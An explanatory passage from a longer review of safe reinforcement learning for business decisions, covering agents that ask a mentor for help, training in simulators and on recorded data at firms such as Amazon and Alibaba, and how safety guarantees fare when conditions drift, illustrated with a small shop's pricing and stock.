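In a simulated maze, the method needed 3,260 labels, compared with 200,000 for methods that label every step. It asked for 80 resets in the mug task and 124 in the peg task, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues say that it still needs thousands of labels and that they have not tested it on real robots. If the agent first meets an irreversible state late in training, the classifier may also mistake it for a reversible one and delay the call for help.

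The bigger difficulty for high-stakes use is that the agent learns about irreversible states by entering them. This is acceptable when "irreversible" means that the robot can't recover alone, since a person can pick up the mug. But nobody can restore the shop's cash or reputation that way. Binary search also assumes that an irreversible state stays irreversible. If a rival closes and customers return, a shop that was beyond recovery in March may be viable in June, and the search could misidentify the point at which recovery became impossible.

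### Survival as a product

If nobody can repair the damage, help has to come before the action. The first section introduced the mentor, who shows the agent on request what to do in the current state. The theory of when to ask begins with Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define μₜ as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is then a product:

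survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

regret = the mentor's survival − the agent's survival

An agent with a 0.999 chance of surviving each day has a 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 0.69, chance of surviving a year. A mentor with a daily chance of 0.9999 survives the year with probability 0.96. Their daily chances differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the agent's regret for the year, the gap between their yearly chances, is 0.27.

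This standard is stricter than the sublinear regret of earlier sections, which requires the average loss per step to shrink toward zero. Here the total loss must shrink toward zero as the planned number of rounds grows, so an agent that plans to run ten times as long must cut its extra risk per round by more than a factor of ten.

The agent never observes μₜ, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It therefore learns only from the mentor's answers.

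### When to ask

Asking every time would be safe but pointless, because the mentor would choose every action. The agent should therefore ask when the current state is unlike any it has asked about before. In each round, it does the following:

1. Propose an action, using a set of candidate policies weighted by how well they have matched the mentor's answers so far.
2. Look through the recorded states in which the mentor took that same action, and find the one most like the current state.
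3. If even that one is further away than a threshold ε, ask the mentor, copy the answer and record it.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action. On a small random share of rounds, ask anyway and use the answer to update the weights.

Suppose the agent decides each evening whether the shop should order stock. One evening the shop has 40 items left, and the agent proposes to wait. If the owner once chose to wait with 42 items left, the agent waits. If the owner has only ever waited with 90 or more, the agent asks for help.

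The rule is safe only if copying what the mentor did in a similar state raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. With L = 0.001 and a distance of 0.1, copying adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to measure distances.

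The 2024 paper also proves that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks on a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof uses a problem with many small dangers. Suppose each state is a number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent faces a million rounds but asks only 1,000 times. Divide the range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies at random between sections, so the mentor's answer in one doesn't help the agent choose in the others.

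The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. That makes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

Learning fails here because the mentor's policy is too irregular. To rule this out, Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states on which the class can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "reorder when stock falls below some level" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule reorders at 40 items but not at 20. The proof also requires either some randomness in which states arise or a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter limit on the class. Under these conditions, both the agent's regret and the share of rounds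 in which it asks for help go to zero as T grows.

### From survival to earning a living

An agent that only has to survive may still earn very little reward. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to MDPs where actions can have permanent effects and the agent must also earn reward. The proof has three steps, which they call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one.

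- **From occasional answers to constant feedback.** Standard algorithms can learn to predict the mentor's action if they see the right answer every time. If the agent asks in only k of T rounds, chosen at random, the bound on its mistakes is the bound for k rounds of constant feedback multiplied by T/k.
- **From avoiding catastrophe to predicting answers.** The agent adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar states. Any mistake that remains then happens in a familiar state, so it adds at most L × ε to the risk.
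- **From earning reward to avoiding catastrophe.** The proof counts as a catastrophe anything that diverts the agent from the course the mentor would have taken. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so even a permanent diversion costs at most T. If the total extra risk of a diversion is p, regret is at most about p × T.

The last step needs no change to the algorithm. It splits regret into two parts: the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have, and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches.

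If n numbers describe each state, the final theorem bounds both regret and the number of queries by an amount of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out logarithms. The exponent is below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. With n = 1 and T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the agent asks about 1,000 times at random and sets ε to 0.01. It makes about ten mistakes, each adding at most 0.01 × L to the risk, for a total of 0.1 × L. Multiplying by 10,000 steps gives regret of 1,000 × L.

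Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can perform well and rely less and less on its mentor in an unfamiliar world with infinitely many states, where mistakes can be permanent and nothing is reset. The proof answers the central question of the first section, but under conditions a shop would struggle to meet.

### Earlier results with a mentor

Kosoy (2019) had already proved a regret guarantee for an agent that asks for help in an MDP with permanent mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time can ask about every one, and that the regret bound grows in proportion to that number. The agent doesn't need to measure similarity, but there can be a great many states. If the shop describes its situation with four numbers and rounds each to ten levels, it has 10,000 states. Kosoy's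 agent also has to update the probability of every hypothesis about how the world works, which is practical only if there are few hypotheses.

Kosoy's result is stronger in one respect, because the agent can eventually do as well as the best policy, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only to match its mentor, because it never uses the rewards it receives. If the owner always charges $14, that agent learns to charge $14 and has zero regret, even if $16 would earn $36 a day more. Kosoy's agent could eventually learn to charge $16 if the owner occasionally tried that price and it was safe to do so.

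Cohen and Hutter (2020), a different paper from the one on destroyed or incapacitated agents, also combines a mentor with Bayesian reasoning about how the world works. According to Plaut and colleagues, this line of work mostly concerns safety. Its reward guarantees use the lenient scoring from the first section, which an agent stuck in Hell can pass.

### What the mentor costs

All these guarantees depend on the mentor's quality. If the owner's decisions give the shop a 0.69 chance of lasting the year, an agent that matches the owner gives it the same chance. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

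The mentor also has to be available, and the number of questions rises quickly with the number of features that describe a state. The table applies the formula above to an agent that makes one decision a day, again ignoring constants.

| Features (n) | Share of days with a question, over one year | Days until the average share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 37% | 1 million |
| 4 | 55% | 10 billion |
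| 10 | 76% | 10²² |

The shop's state includes at least four features: cash, stock, season and the number of regular customers. The owner would have to answer about 202 questions in the first year. That means answering on more than half of all days, so the owner would still be doing much of the job. If each question takes $5 worth of the owner's time, the total cost is about $1,010, or 14% of the shop's annual profit of $7,300. The formula gives an upper bound, so a real agent might ask less often.

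Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with a set of past data so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of state. The shop may already have years of records of what the owner did and when, so this is one of the more promising ways to reduce the number of questions.

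It is less clear what the agent should do when the owner is on holiday, because the algorithm has no fallback. Liaw and Plaut's agent from the first section can abstain instead, but a shop that closes for the day still pays $280 in fixed costs. Plaut and colleagues hope agents could also learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning, though their model doesn't include this.

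The agent must also recognise unfamiliar states reliably. The proof assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look almost identical, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a description that puts them far apart. The shop's agent could similarly mistake an unfamiliar state for a familiar one when stock and season look normal but a rival has just opened across the street.

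The proofs in both papers also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed from the start, so the right answer in a given state never changes. The 2025 paper also fixes how each action leads from one state to the next. The 2024 paper lets the risks vary between rounds, but only within the limits set by local generalization and the fixed policy. The algorithm therefore never discards an old answer. Suppose the supplier raises the item's cost from $4 to $12, and the owner would now charge much more than $14. If the agent's description of the state leaves out the supplier's price, the state looks familiar, so the agent charges $14 without asking. With 30 buyers, the shop earns $60 and loses $220 a day.

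Adding the supplier's price as a fifth feature would prompt the agent to ask for help when the price changes, but it would raise the share of days with questions in the first year from 55% to 61%. Adding features also helps only with changes that somebody thought to record. Using the date as a feature could cover the rest, but each new day would then be further from the oldest records. Because the bound on queries grows with the nth power of the distance between the most different states, it would soon exceed the number of days and no longer limit how often the agent has to ask.

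## Training in simulators and on past data, and why it transfers poorly to real firms

Training an agent that asks the owner for advice on half of all days takes too much of the owner's time, and an agent that experiments on real customers may ruin the shop. Both problems can be avoided with a simulator, a program that stands in for the real shop by taking the agent's action and returning the next state and reward. The agent can bankrupt the simulated shop many times, since it can be reset after each failure.

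An agent can also practise very quickly in a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an agent that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba trained to bid for advertising space. It practised on 200 billion simulated auctions in about two hours.

With a perfect simulator, an agent would make all its ruinous mistakes in simulation, and the real shop would receive a finished policy. The racing agent from the first section came close to this. Most simulators are less accurate, which creates a transfer gap, the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the real setting.

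One way to narrow the gap is domain randomisation, in which every practice run uses a slightly different simulator. The designer may not know how slippery a floor is or how sensitive customers are to price, so the program draws these quantities at random from a plausible range. A policy that does well across the range should do well in reality, as long as the real values fall within it. Gazi and colleagues report that the racing agent trained against varied opponents for a similar reason.

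Suppose the shop loses s of its 30 daily buyers for every dollar it adds to its $14 price. It then earns

(p − 4) × (30 − s × (p − 14))

a day at price p, and the best price is 9 + 15/s dollars. If s is 2, that is $16.50. If the designer draws s evenly from the range 1 to 5, the best single price is $14, which the shop already charges. A wide range protects the shop but may leave it with nothing to gain. The agent can do better if its policy takes recent sales into account, because it can then learn in practice to estimate s and adjust the price.

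### Replaying recorded demand

Designers don't always have to invent the customers. Backtesting runs a new policy against recorded history, as InvEvolve did with its ordering rules. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, turned Amazon's sales history into a simulator for an agent that orders stock. Each week, the simulator computes:

stock = last week's leftover stock + deliveries

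sales = the smaller of demand and stock

reward = price × sales − unit cost × units ordered

Demand, price and unit cost come from the records, and delivery times come from a forecasting model. The method assumes that the agent's orders affect none of these. Amazon often matches its competitors' prices, so even the price is largely outside the agent's control.

Under this assumption, a developer can use one recorded history to evaluate any ordering policy. In a general reinforcement learning problem, the agent might have to try every sequence of actions, and 26 weekly choices between ordering and waiting produce about 67 million sequences. Madeka and colleagues prove that their problem needs only about as much data as ordinary prediction.

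The agent was trained on 104 weeks of data from a sample of 80,000 products and tested on 19 later weeks. It earned 79% of what a planner with perfect foresight would have earned. A standard rule that orders up to a target stock level earned 65%, and the best conventional rule earned 74%. The agent beat the standard rule by about 21%, but the best conventional rule by only 7%.

A 26-week live trial followed, in which 10,000 products were randomly assigned to the agent or to Amazon's existing system. Stock levels were about 12% lower (±6 percentage points) for the products the agent managed, with no detectable change in revenue.

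Alibaba has gone further, and by October 2025 it was using a single learned policy to order all the stock it manages on Tmall, its online store, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *DeepStock*). An earlier pilot on hand-picked problem products cut the average time that stock sat in a warehouse by 9.5 days. After the main rollout, the reduction was one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in how often products ran out. These later figures partly depend on a simulator, because they compare the new policy with a simulation of the old one.

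Alibaba's neural network doesn't choose an order directly. It chooses a target, and the program orders

max(target − stock on hand or on its way, 0).

This discourages obvious mistakes, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is full. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) similarly build known features of good ordering policies into the network and find that this can make the policy more reliable on new data.

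### Learning from records alone

An agent can also learn without a simulator through offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards. The agent's value estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the records, and it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. Because it collects no new data, it can't correct these errors.

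The usual remedy is pessimism, which means treating uncertain actions as worse than they look. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of total future reward after action a in state s. A popular method, conservative Q-learning, trains the agent to minimise its ordinary prediction error plus

α × (log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − the average Q of recorded actions).

The logarithm is close to the highest Q among all the actions. Training therefore lowers high estimates unless the recorded actions support them, and α sets how strongly it does so.

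Rawat describes how Meta used this method to tune its advertising bids. The agent considered only bids close to those of the existing rule. In a simulator with randomly varied audiences and budgets, an α of 0 or 0.01 made performance swing abruptly, while an α of 1 barely improved on the existing rule. Of the four values tested, only 0.1 gave a steady and worthwhile gain.

Offline learning has also worked for cooling commercial buildings. In a 2022 project that Rawat reviews, an agent learned from the operating records of two cooling plants. Every five minutes, it considered many possible settings. It ruled out any for which a predicted sensor reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeded a limit, then chose the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use. If no setting passed, the existing controller took over.

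The agent and the existing controller ran each plant on alternate days for about three months. The agent used 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops and apartments. The savings were larger in cooler weather, and neither test covered high summer, so savings over a full year may be smaller.

These problems suit simulators and offline learning because their most unpredictable parts don't react to the agent. The cooling plant doesn't affect the weather, and most shoppers don't know how many units Amazon ordered. The cooling agent also received about 10,000 new records a month, while a shop that sets one price a day gets about 30.

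Rawat distinguishes problems by whether the agent's actions affect the process that generates the data. If they don't, ordinary prediction followed by a fixed decision rule may be enough. Pricing is harder, because the price affects how many people buy.

### How a good fit produces a bad price

Suppose the shop has tried three prices and sold an average of 32 items a day at $13, 30 at $14 and 28 at $15. The line q = 58 − 2p fits these sales exactly. A simulator built on it predicts daily earnings of

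(p − 4) × (58 − 2p).

The agent tries every price in the simulator and picks $16.50, with a predicted 25 customers and $312.50 in earnings a day. At $14, the shop earns $300.

But a rival across the street sells the same item for $15. Customers had no reason to cross the street while the shop charged $15 or less, so the records show no sign of the rival. At $16.50, only ten customers buy, and the shop earns $125 a day before fixed costs and loses $155 after them. One day at $16.50 instead of $14 cancels out 14 days of the predicted gain.

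The simulator was accurate at every price the shop had tried. The agent chose a price outside that range because an error in the simulator made that price look best, which often happens when many options are compared. More training in the simulator doesn't help, since it only brings the agent closer to the policy that scores highest there.

A model's accuracy on past data is also a poor guide to how well the resulting policy will perform. Rawat cites tests with a simulated running cheetah in which the correlation between accuracy and performance was as low as 0.07. Researchers could also alter a model so that it fit the data just as well but led to half the reward.

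Pessimism would have helped the shop by keeping the agent within the recorded prices. The simulator predicts $308 a day at $15, only $4.50 less than at $16.50. Staying at $15 therefore gives up $4.50 a day if the line is right and avoids losing $183 a day if the rival is there. Domain randomisation would have helped less unless the designer had thought to include the rival, because varying the slope of the line never produces a sudden drop above $15.

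### Customers, staff and rivals respond

A simulator that replays last year's demand also leaves out any response to the new policy. If the shop cuts its price to $13, the rival might match it the next day.

According to Rawat, Alibaba's bidding agents raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35% in a live test with ten advertisers who bid on different keywords, but the same method raised them by only 6% with a thousand competing advertisers. Each agent treated the others as part of a fixed environment, so together they bid up the price of advertising. The gain rose to 13% when Alibaba also rewarded every agent for the total sales of all the advertisers, which the shop can hardly arrange with its rival.

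Customers also learn what to expect from a policy. Rawat simulated a market in which shoppers compare each discount with the average of earlier ones, so generous discounts today make later ones less attractive. A policy that maximised the immediate margin earned 3.61 per sequence of customers, while one that never offered a discount earned 3.95.

Staff may ignore the agent's recommendations. Managers at a Chinese budget hotel chain would not follow a room allocation they couldn't explain, so the agent recommended only an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%, and a conventional program worked out how many rooms to offer at each rate.

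A hotel chain had no simulator of demand that it could trust, so its reinforcement learning agent learned from real bookings at five hotels in Shanghai. Revenue per available room rose 11.8% relative to a weighted mix of similar hotels. A firm can therefore sometimes do without a simulator, but this chain had about 2,000 hotels, so a poor result at five would not have threatened the business.

### Lost sales and untried prices

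If a shop stocks 30 units of a product and sells them all, the owner knows only that customers wanted at least 30. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) points out that sales records can show what would have happened with less stock, but not with more. An agent that mistakes sales for demand will underestimate demand and order too little, and the smaller order will then hide still more demand.

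Zhang and colleagues' algorithm uses this one-sidedness. It tries the policies that yield the most information, such as those with the largest orders, and uses the results to evaluate the rest. These large orders would leave the shop with unsold stock. The algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of time and doesn't depend on the number of states.

Amazon estimates lost sales from visits to its website:

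corrected demand = sales + (sales per page view × page views while out of stock).

If 5% of page views lead to a sale and 60 people view a product while it is out of stock, an online shop can estimate that it lost three sales. Alibaba estimates lost sales by extrapolating from the time of day when the product ran out. A street shop could also extrapolate this way if its till records the time of each sale, but it usually can't count the people who saw an empty shelf and left.

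These corrections can be wrong, and more data of the same kind may not help. Madeka and colleagues prove an error bound in which one term shrinks as the number of products grows, but the term for errors in the filled-in data doesn't.

Earnings at untried prices are even harder to estimate. If 30 people a day buy at $14, and a higher price never attracts extra buyers, then between 0 and 30 would buy at $16.50, and the shop could earn anywhere from $0 to $375 a day. Any narrower estimate depends on a further assumption, such as that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

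The owner could use a language model to simulate the missing customers, asking it to imagine a hundred different shoppers and counting how many would pay $16.50 for the item. But simulated shoppers spend no real money, and their answers may not reflect the rival unless someone mentions it. Matching real sales from $13 to $15 wouldn't show that the answers are right at $16.50, because the straight line fits those sales perfectly and is still wrong at $16.50. Simulated customers are probably more useful for suggesting which prices to test than for replacing a test with real customers.

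Even records that include every price can mislead. In the same simulated market, Rawat tested whether standard methods could rank six pricing policies from 500 recorded sequences of 40 customers. When the seller had drawn every discount at random, the main method's ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking, which is no better than chance. When the seller had used one of seven pricing policies throughout each sequence, with some random variation, the correlation was 0.70.

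The best policy was never to offer a discount, which gradually changes what customers expect. Customers almost never formed those expectations when discounts were random, so the first set of records contained little evidence about customers who had them. For the same reason, the shop would learn little from scattered days at $16 about customers who have seen that price all year.

### Missing rules and old records

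*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) notes that users of these methods work on making the simulator realistic instead of simplifying the problem. It lists complications in real inventory problems, including multiple storage locations, changing demand and how customers respond when a product runs out.

In Amazon's first simulator, each order arrived in full and in one delivery. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* that a supplier may send only 75 of 100 units, spread a delivery over several weeks or insist on a minimum order. They trained a model of deliveries on purchase orders for 250,000 products and added it to the simulator.

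In the improved simulator, an agent trained under the old assumptions earned 9.6% more than a standard ordering rule, while one trained with the new delivery model earned 17.8% more than the rule. The missing details had therefore reduced the gain by about eight percentage points. Madeka and colleagues had warned of this kind of error. If suppliers often send less than the full order, a policy that always orders extra may do better in reality than in the simulator. They recommend continually checking the simulator against reality.

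Laws can also limit what a firm does and how it measures the result. When Alibaba tested a pricing agent on Tmall, it could not legally show different customers different prices at the same time. Rawat reports that Alibaba instead compared products priced by the agent with similar products priced by people. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the two groups of products may differ in other ways.

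Records also go out of date. Alibaba aims to retrain its ordering policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so the oldest records are about 135 days old when a new policy replaces it. Amazon's backtests used data that ended in August 2019 and February 2020, just before the pandemic changed how people shopped, so they don't show how the agents would have performed during such a sudden change.

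### How much of the gain survives

Few firms publish both simulated and live results for the same system. The table shows four cases, the first two from Andaz and colleagues and the last two from Rawat.

| System | Simulator or recorded data | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon ordering, simple deliveries | 9.6% more reward | No significant change |
| Amazon ordering, realistic deliveries | 17.8% more reward | 3.5% and 2.7% more |
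| Meta advertising bids | Over 0.5% better | 0.17% and 0.16% better |
| YouTube video compression | 4.7% or 6.3% fewer bits, depending on the version | About 4% fewer bits |

In every case, the live result was smaller than predicted, and in the ordering and bidding cases the live gain was at most about a third of the predicted one. These comparisons are inexact because Amazon's backtests and live trials covered different periods and may have used different versions of the existing policy, and YouTube's live figure comes from different videos.

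The suppliers' response to the new policy probably doesn't explain the shortfall at Amazon. Andaz and colleagues found that their model predicted deliveries about as well for the agent's orders as for the existing system's.

A recommendation system trained on past data can start out no better than the one it replaces. Rawat describes a Facebook agent that decided which notifications to send. It first trained on the previous system's records, and in live tests it initially performed as well as that system. Its improvement came from retraining every day on the results of its own decisions.

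Rawat puts the typical live improvement over a good existing method at one or two percent. For the shop, 2% of $300 is $6 a day, which would raise its daily profit from $20 to $26. That gain is worth having, but it adds up to only $2,190 a year.

### Why small firms fare worse

All these systems belong to large companies or had one as a partner, so the evidence about small firms is indirect. The most relevant measurements come from simulated experiments by Xie and colleagues at Alibaba. In one, they gave an agent 31 days of demand for ten products and used half the products to check its progress. Compared with the best possible policy, its costs appeared to be 2% lower on those products but were 15% higher on new ones. Building in the target-stock formula reduced the excess to 8%.

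A longer history doesn't fully make up for having few products. With another training method, a policy trained on 129 days of data from five products cost 8.3% more than the best possible policy. A policy trained on 33 days of data from twenty products, which is about the same number of daily records, cost only 3.5% more.

The error bound from Madeka and colleagues is also much looser for a firm with few products. If an agent compares 1,000 policies using complete records for 80,000 independent products, the bound gives 95% confidence that no estimate is off by more than 0.8% of the full range of possible rewards. With 20 products, the margin is 51%, which is too wide to be useful.

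Such policies also seem to have less effect on products that sell slowly. When Alibaba introduced its policy for domestic products, the time in stock fell by 4.0 days for the fastest sellers but only 0.6 days for the slowest. Most of a small shop's products would probably count as slow sellers by Alibaba's standards.

The argument about staff and costs is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on a small firm. Xie and colleagues say that Alibaba's earlier learning system needed a dedicated team of scientists, while a conventional forecasting system needed engineers and one or two scientists. One training run of the new system on 50,000 products took about a day, and the team did ten runs in a row to find good settings.

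A large firm can spread this work over a huge number of products. Alibaba estimates that holding less stock saves it about 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs. That is at most about 13 yuan, or $2, for each of more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. At the same rate, a shop with 200 products would save about $400 a year, too little to pay someone to build and maintain a simulator.

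Small firms also tend to have less informative records. Rawat warns against using reinforcement learning when decisions are rare or when nobody recorded how likely each past action was to be chosen.

Backtesting stock orders may still be worthwhile for a small shop. The owner could use a spreadsheet to test a few simple ordering rules against last year's sales, with a rough allowance for days when the shop ran out. The owner can't test prices this way, because each recorded visitor saw only one price. To learn how customers respond to a different price, the shop has to charge it.

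## Whether safety guarantees survive when conditions change

The five approaches differ first in whether their guarantees hold when conditions drift. Most of the proofs described so far assume that conditions stay fixed, and Chandak and colleagues' algorithm allows only for smooth trends. How much conditions can change before a guarantee fails depends partly on how theorists measure change.

### Regret against a moving target

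The first section measured regret against one fixed policy, which can be too easy a standard when conditions change. Suppose a price of $16 earns $336 a day in the summer half of the year and $240 in the winter half, while $14 earns $300 all year. The best fixed price is $14, so a shop that always charges it has no regret by that standard, even though it gives up $36 every summer day.

Dynamic regret counts this loss because it compares the agent with the best choice for each day:

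dynamic regret = (m*₁ − m₁) + (m*₂ − m₂) + … + (m*_T − m_T)

Here m*ₜ is the average reward of the best option on day t, and mₜ is the average reward of the option the agent chose. If everything could change every day, no algorithm could keep this total low, because yesterday's results would not help predict today's. Theorists therefore limit the total amount of change. The variation budget V is the sum, over all T days, of the largest day-to-day change in any option's average reward.

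For bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi proved in 2014 that the best achievable dynamic regret is of order

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

for a fixed number of options. A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose the agent discards its data every L days. Learning costs about √L in each block, and there are T/L blocks, so learning costs T/√L in total. Within a block the data may be up to L days old, which adds a loss of about L × V over the whole period. The sum is smallest when L is about (T/V)^(2/3), and each part then comes to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

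If V stays at 1, the formula gives a regret of 100 after 1,000 days and 400 after 8,000 days, so the average daily loss falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Under steady drift, V grows in proportion to time. With V = cT, the formula becomes c^(1/3) × T, so the average daily loss stays at c^(1/3) because the agent's old knowledge goes out of date as fast as it learns.

If the shop can earn at most $600 a day, drift of 60 cents a day corresponds to c = 0.001. The average loss is then 0.1, or $60 a day, which is three times the shop's profit. This ignores constants, so the real figure could be quite different. Whatever the constants are, the loss grows with the cube root of the drift, so the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the loss.

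### What to forget

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual ways of handling drift. With a sliding window, the agent uses only the most recent results and discards older ones, even if nothing has changed. A softer version gives each result less weight as it ages. With periodic restarts, the agent discards all its data on a schedule, including the most recent results. With change detection, it discards its data only when new results differ too much from its predictions. This preserves useful data while conditions are stable, but the agent relies on outdated data until it detects a change.

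All these methods can discard information the agent will need again. If the shop's agent discards what it learned last winter, it has to relearn winter prices every year.

The right window length depends on how noisy the results are. The shop's daily earnings have a standard deviation of about $46. Suppose average earnings at $14 are falling by 20 cents a day. An average over 336 days has a margin of error of $5, but it is about $34 too high because it reflects the shop's earnings from about half a year ago. An average over 100 days is $10 too high, with a margin of error of $9. If the longer average is $300, the shop appears to make $20 a day in profit when it is losing about $14.

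### When a safe policy becomes unsafe

Drift can make a safe policy unsafe, and the safety limit may also need to change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, points out that designers can usually specify constraints only for the initial conditions, and that these constraints may be unsafe later. If the shop's rent rises by $15 a day, its break-even point goes from $280 to $295, and some prices that the agent certified against the old figure now lose money even though the customers haven't changed.

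Finding out that a policy has become unsafe takes data. Suppose average earnings at $14 drop from $300 to $270, so the shop loses $10 a day. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 20 days of sales to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop, and the shop loses about $200 in the meantime. If the agent repeats the test every day, it needs a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms, which makes the wait longer. The shop can afford the loss, but a helicopter may crash within seconds of a change.

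*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) combines change detection with SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small drone. After each flight, the drone's performance is compared with the algorithm's prediction. If the two differ by more than noise and uncertainty can explain, the algorithm discards its data, switches to a backup controller and starts exploring again from there.

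In one simulation, the researchers cut the settings of another part of the drone's control system to 65% of their normal values partway through. A version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed in all 50 runs after the change, because it still relied on its old certificates. A version that had stopped exploring after 15 rounds never crashed, and neither did the new algorithm. On a real drone, with the settings cut to 40%, both versions of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs, and the new algorithm did not crash.

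Its guarantee needs a backup controller that is safe in all conditions, and the shop's $14 price doesn't meet that requirement. It also assumes that the algorithm detects every change that matters, and that the controller in use when a change happens doesn't cause a crash before the algorithm detects it. Detection is hard to guarantee because the threshold from the theory rises over time, so the algorithm could miss later changes. Holzapfel and colleagues lowered the threshold in their experiments.

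### Certificates that expire

Li and colleagues argue that a change detector may not trigger reliably. In their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, every certificate weakens with age, even without evidence of a change, so the safe set can shrink as well as grow.

The owner has to supply one more number, D, which is the most that earnings at any price can change from one day to the next. TVSafeOpt subtracts D from SafeOpt's lower bound for a price at distance d, so it certifies that price only if

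l − L × d − D ≥ h.

Each day it also widens its old confidence intervals by D in both directions before combining them with new results.

Suppose the shop knows that a price of $14 earns at least $295, and L is $20 per dollar as before. With D = $1, TVSafeOpt certifies prices within (295 − 280 − 1)/20 = $0.70 of $14. If the shop then stopped collecting data, the lower bound would fall by $1 a day. The certified range would shrink to $0.35 on either side of $14 after a week and to $14 alone after two weeks. A day later it would be empty, and the algorithm would stop.

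The shop collects data every day, but perhaps not fast enough. Suppose it estimates today's earnings at $14 by averaging recent days, and the average is $300. Over 18 days, noise could throw that estimate off by about $18 at 95% confidence, and drift of up to $1 a day could add another $8.50. The shop can therefore be confident only that $14 earns at least $273 or so, which is below the break-even point. A shorter average has more noise and a longer one allows for more drift, so 18 days is about the best it can do. The shop therefore can't certify the price it already charges, and could do so only if earnings never changed by more than about 40 cents a day. The safety margin grows with the cube root of D, for the same reason that the cube root of V appears in the regret formula.

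If the owner's limits on how much conditions can change are correct and the confidence intervals are valid, every action in TVSafeOpt's safe set is safe at every step, with a probability chosen in advance. This holds even if conditions never stop changing. The performance guarantee is weaker because it applies only once conditions have stopped changing for long enough.

TVSafeOpt's extra caution made it perform worse than SafeOpt in a simulation of three gas compressors that had to meet changing demand while using as little power as possible. Its safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and its total regret was 74.9% higher. In a simpler artificial problem, where the starting point itself became unsafe at times, TVSafeOpt's regret was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's. Allowing for drift can therefore improve performance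 as well as safety, though not when conditions change as sharply as they did for the compressors.

The owner also has to know D, and experiments are a poor way to find it, since a year with little change doesn't rule out a sudden change in the next. Li and colleagues offer a version that works without D or L, but its safety depends entirely on the statistical model of how results vary over time.

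### Constrained MDPs when the limit moves

Expected harm is harder to control than the safety of single actions, because drift can affect the rewards, the harm actions cause and the transitions between states. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, gave the first provably efficient algorithm for this case. They measure drift with variation budgets, as in the bandit problem, and add a budget for how much the best policy changes from one episode to the next. The algorithm needs these budgets, or upper limits on them, as inputs.

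The proof also requires one of two conditions. Either some policy in every episode beats the safety limit by at least a known margin γ, or the agent knows how much the constraint can change within each block of episodes. Ding and Lavaei suggest that the second condition suits an energy supplier with a good forecast of demand.

With a margin γ and a finite number of states, regret and violation are both at most of order

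(1/γ) × S^(2/3) × A^(1/3) × H^(5/2) × B^(1/3) × M^(2/3),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, M is the number of episodes and B is the total variation. The last two factors match the bandit rate. Under steady drift, B grows in proportion to M, so the bound on average violation never shrinks. A firm near its limit also does badly again. Reducing γ from $50 to $10 makes the bound five times as large.

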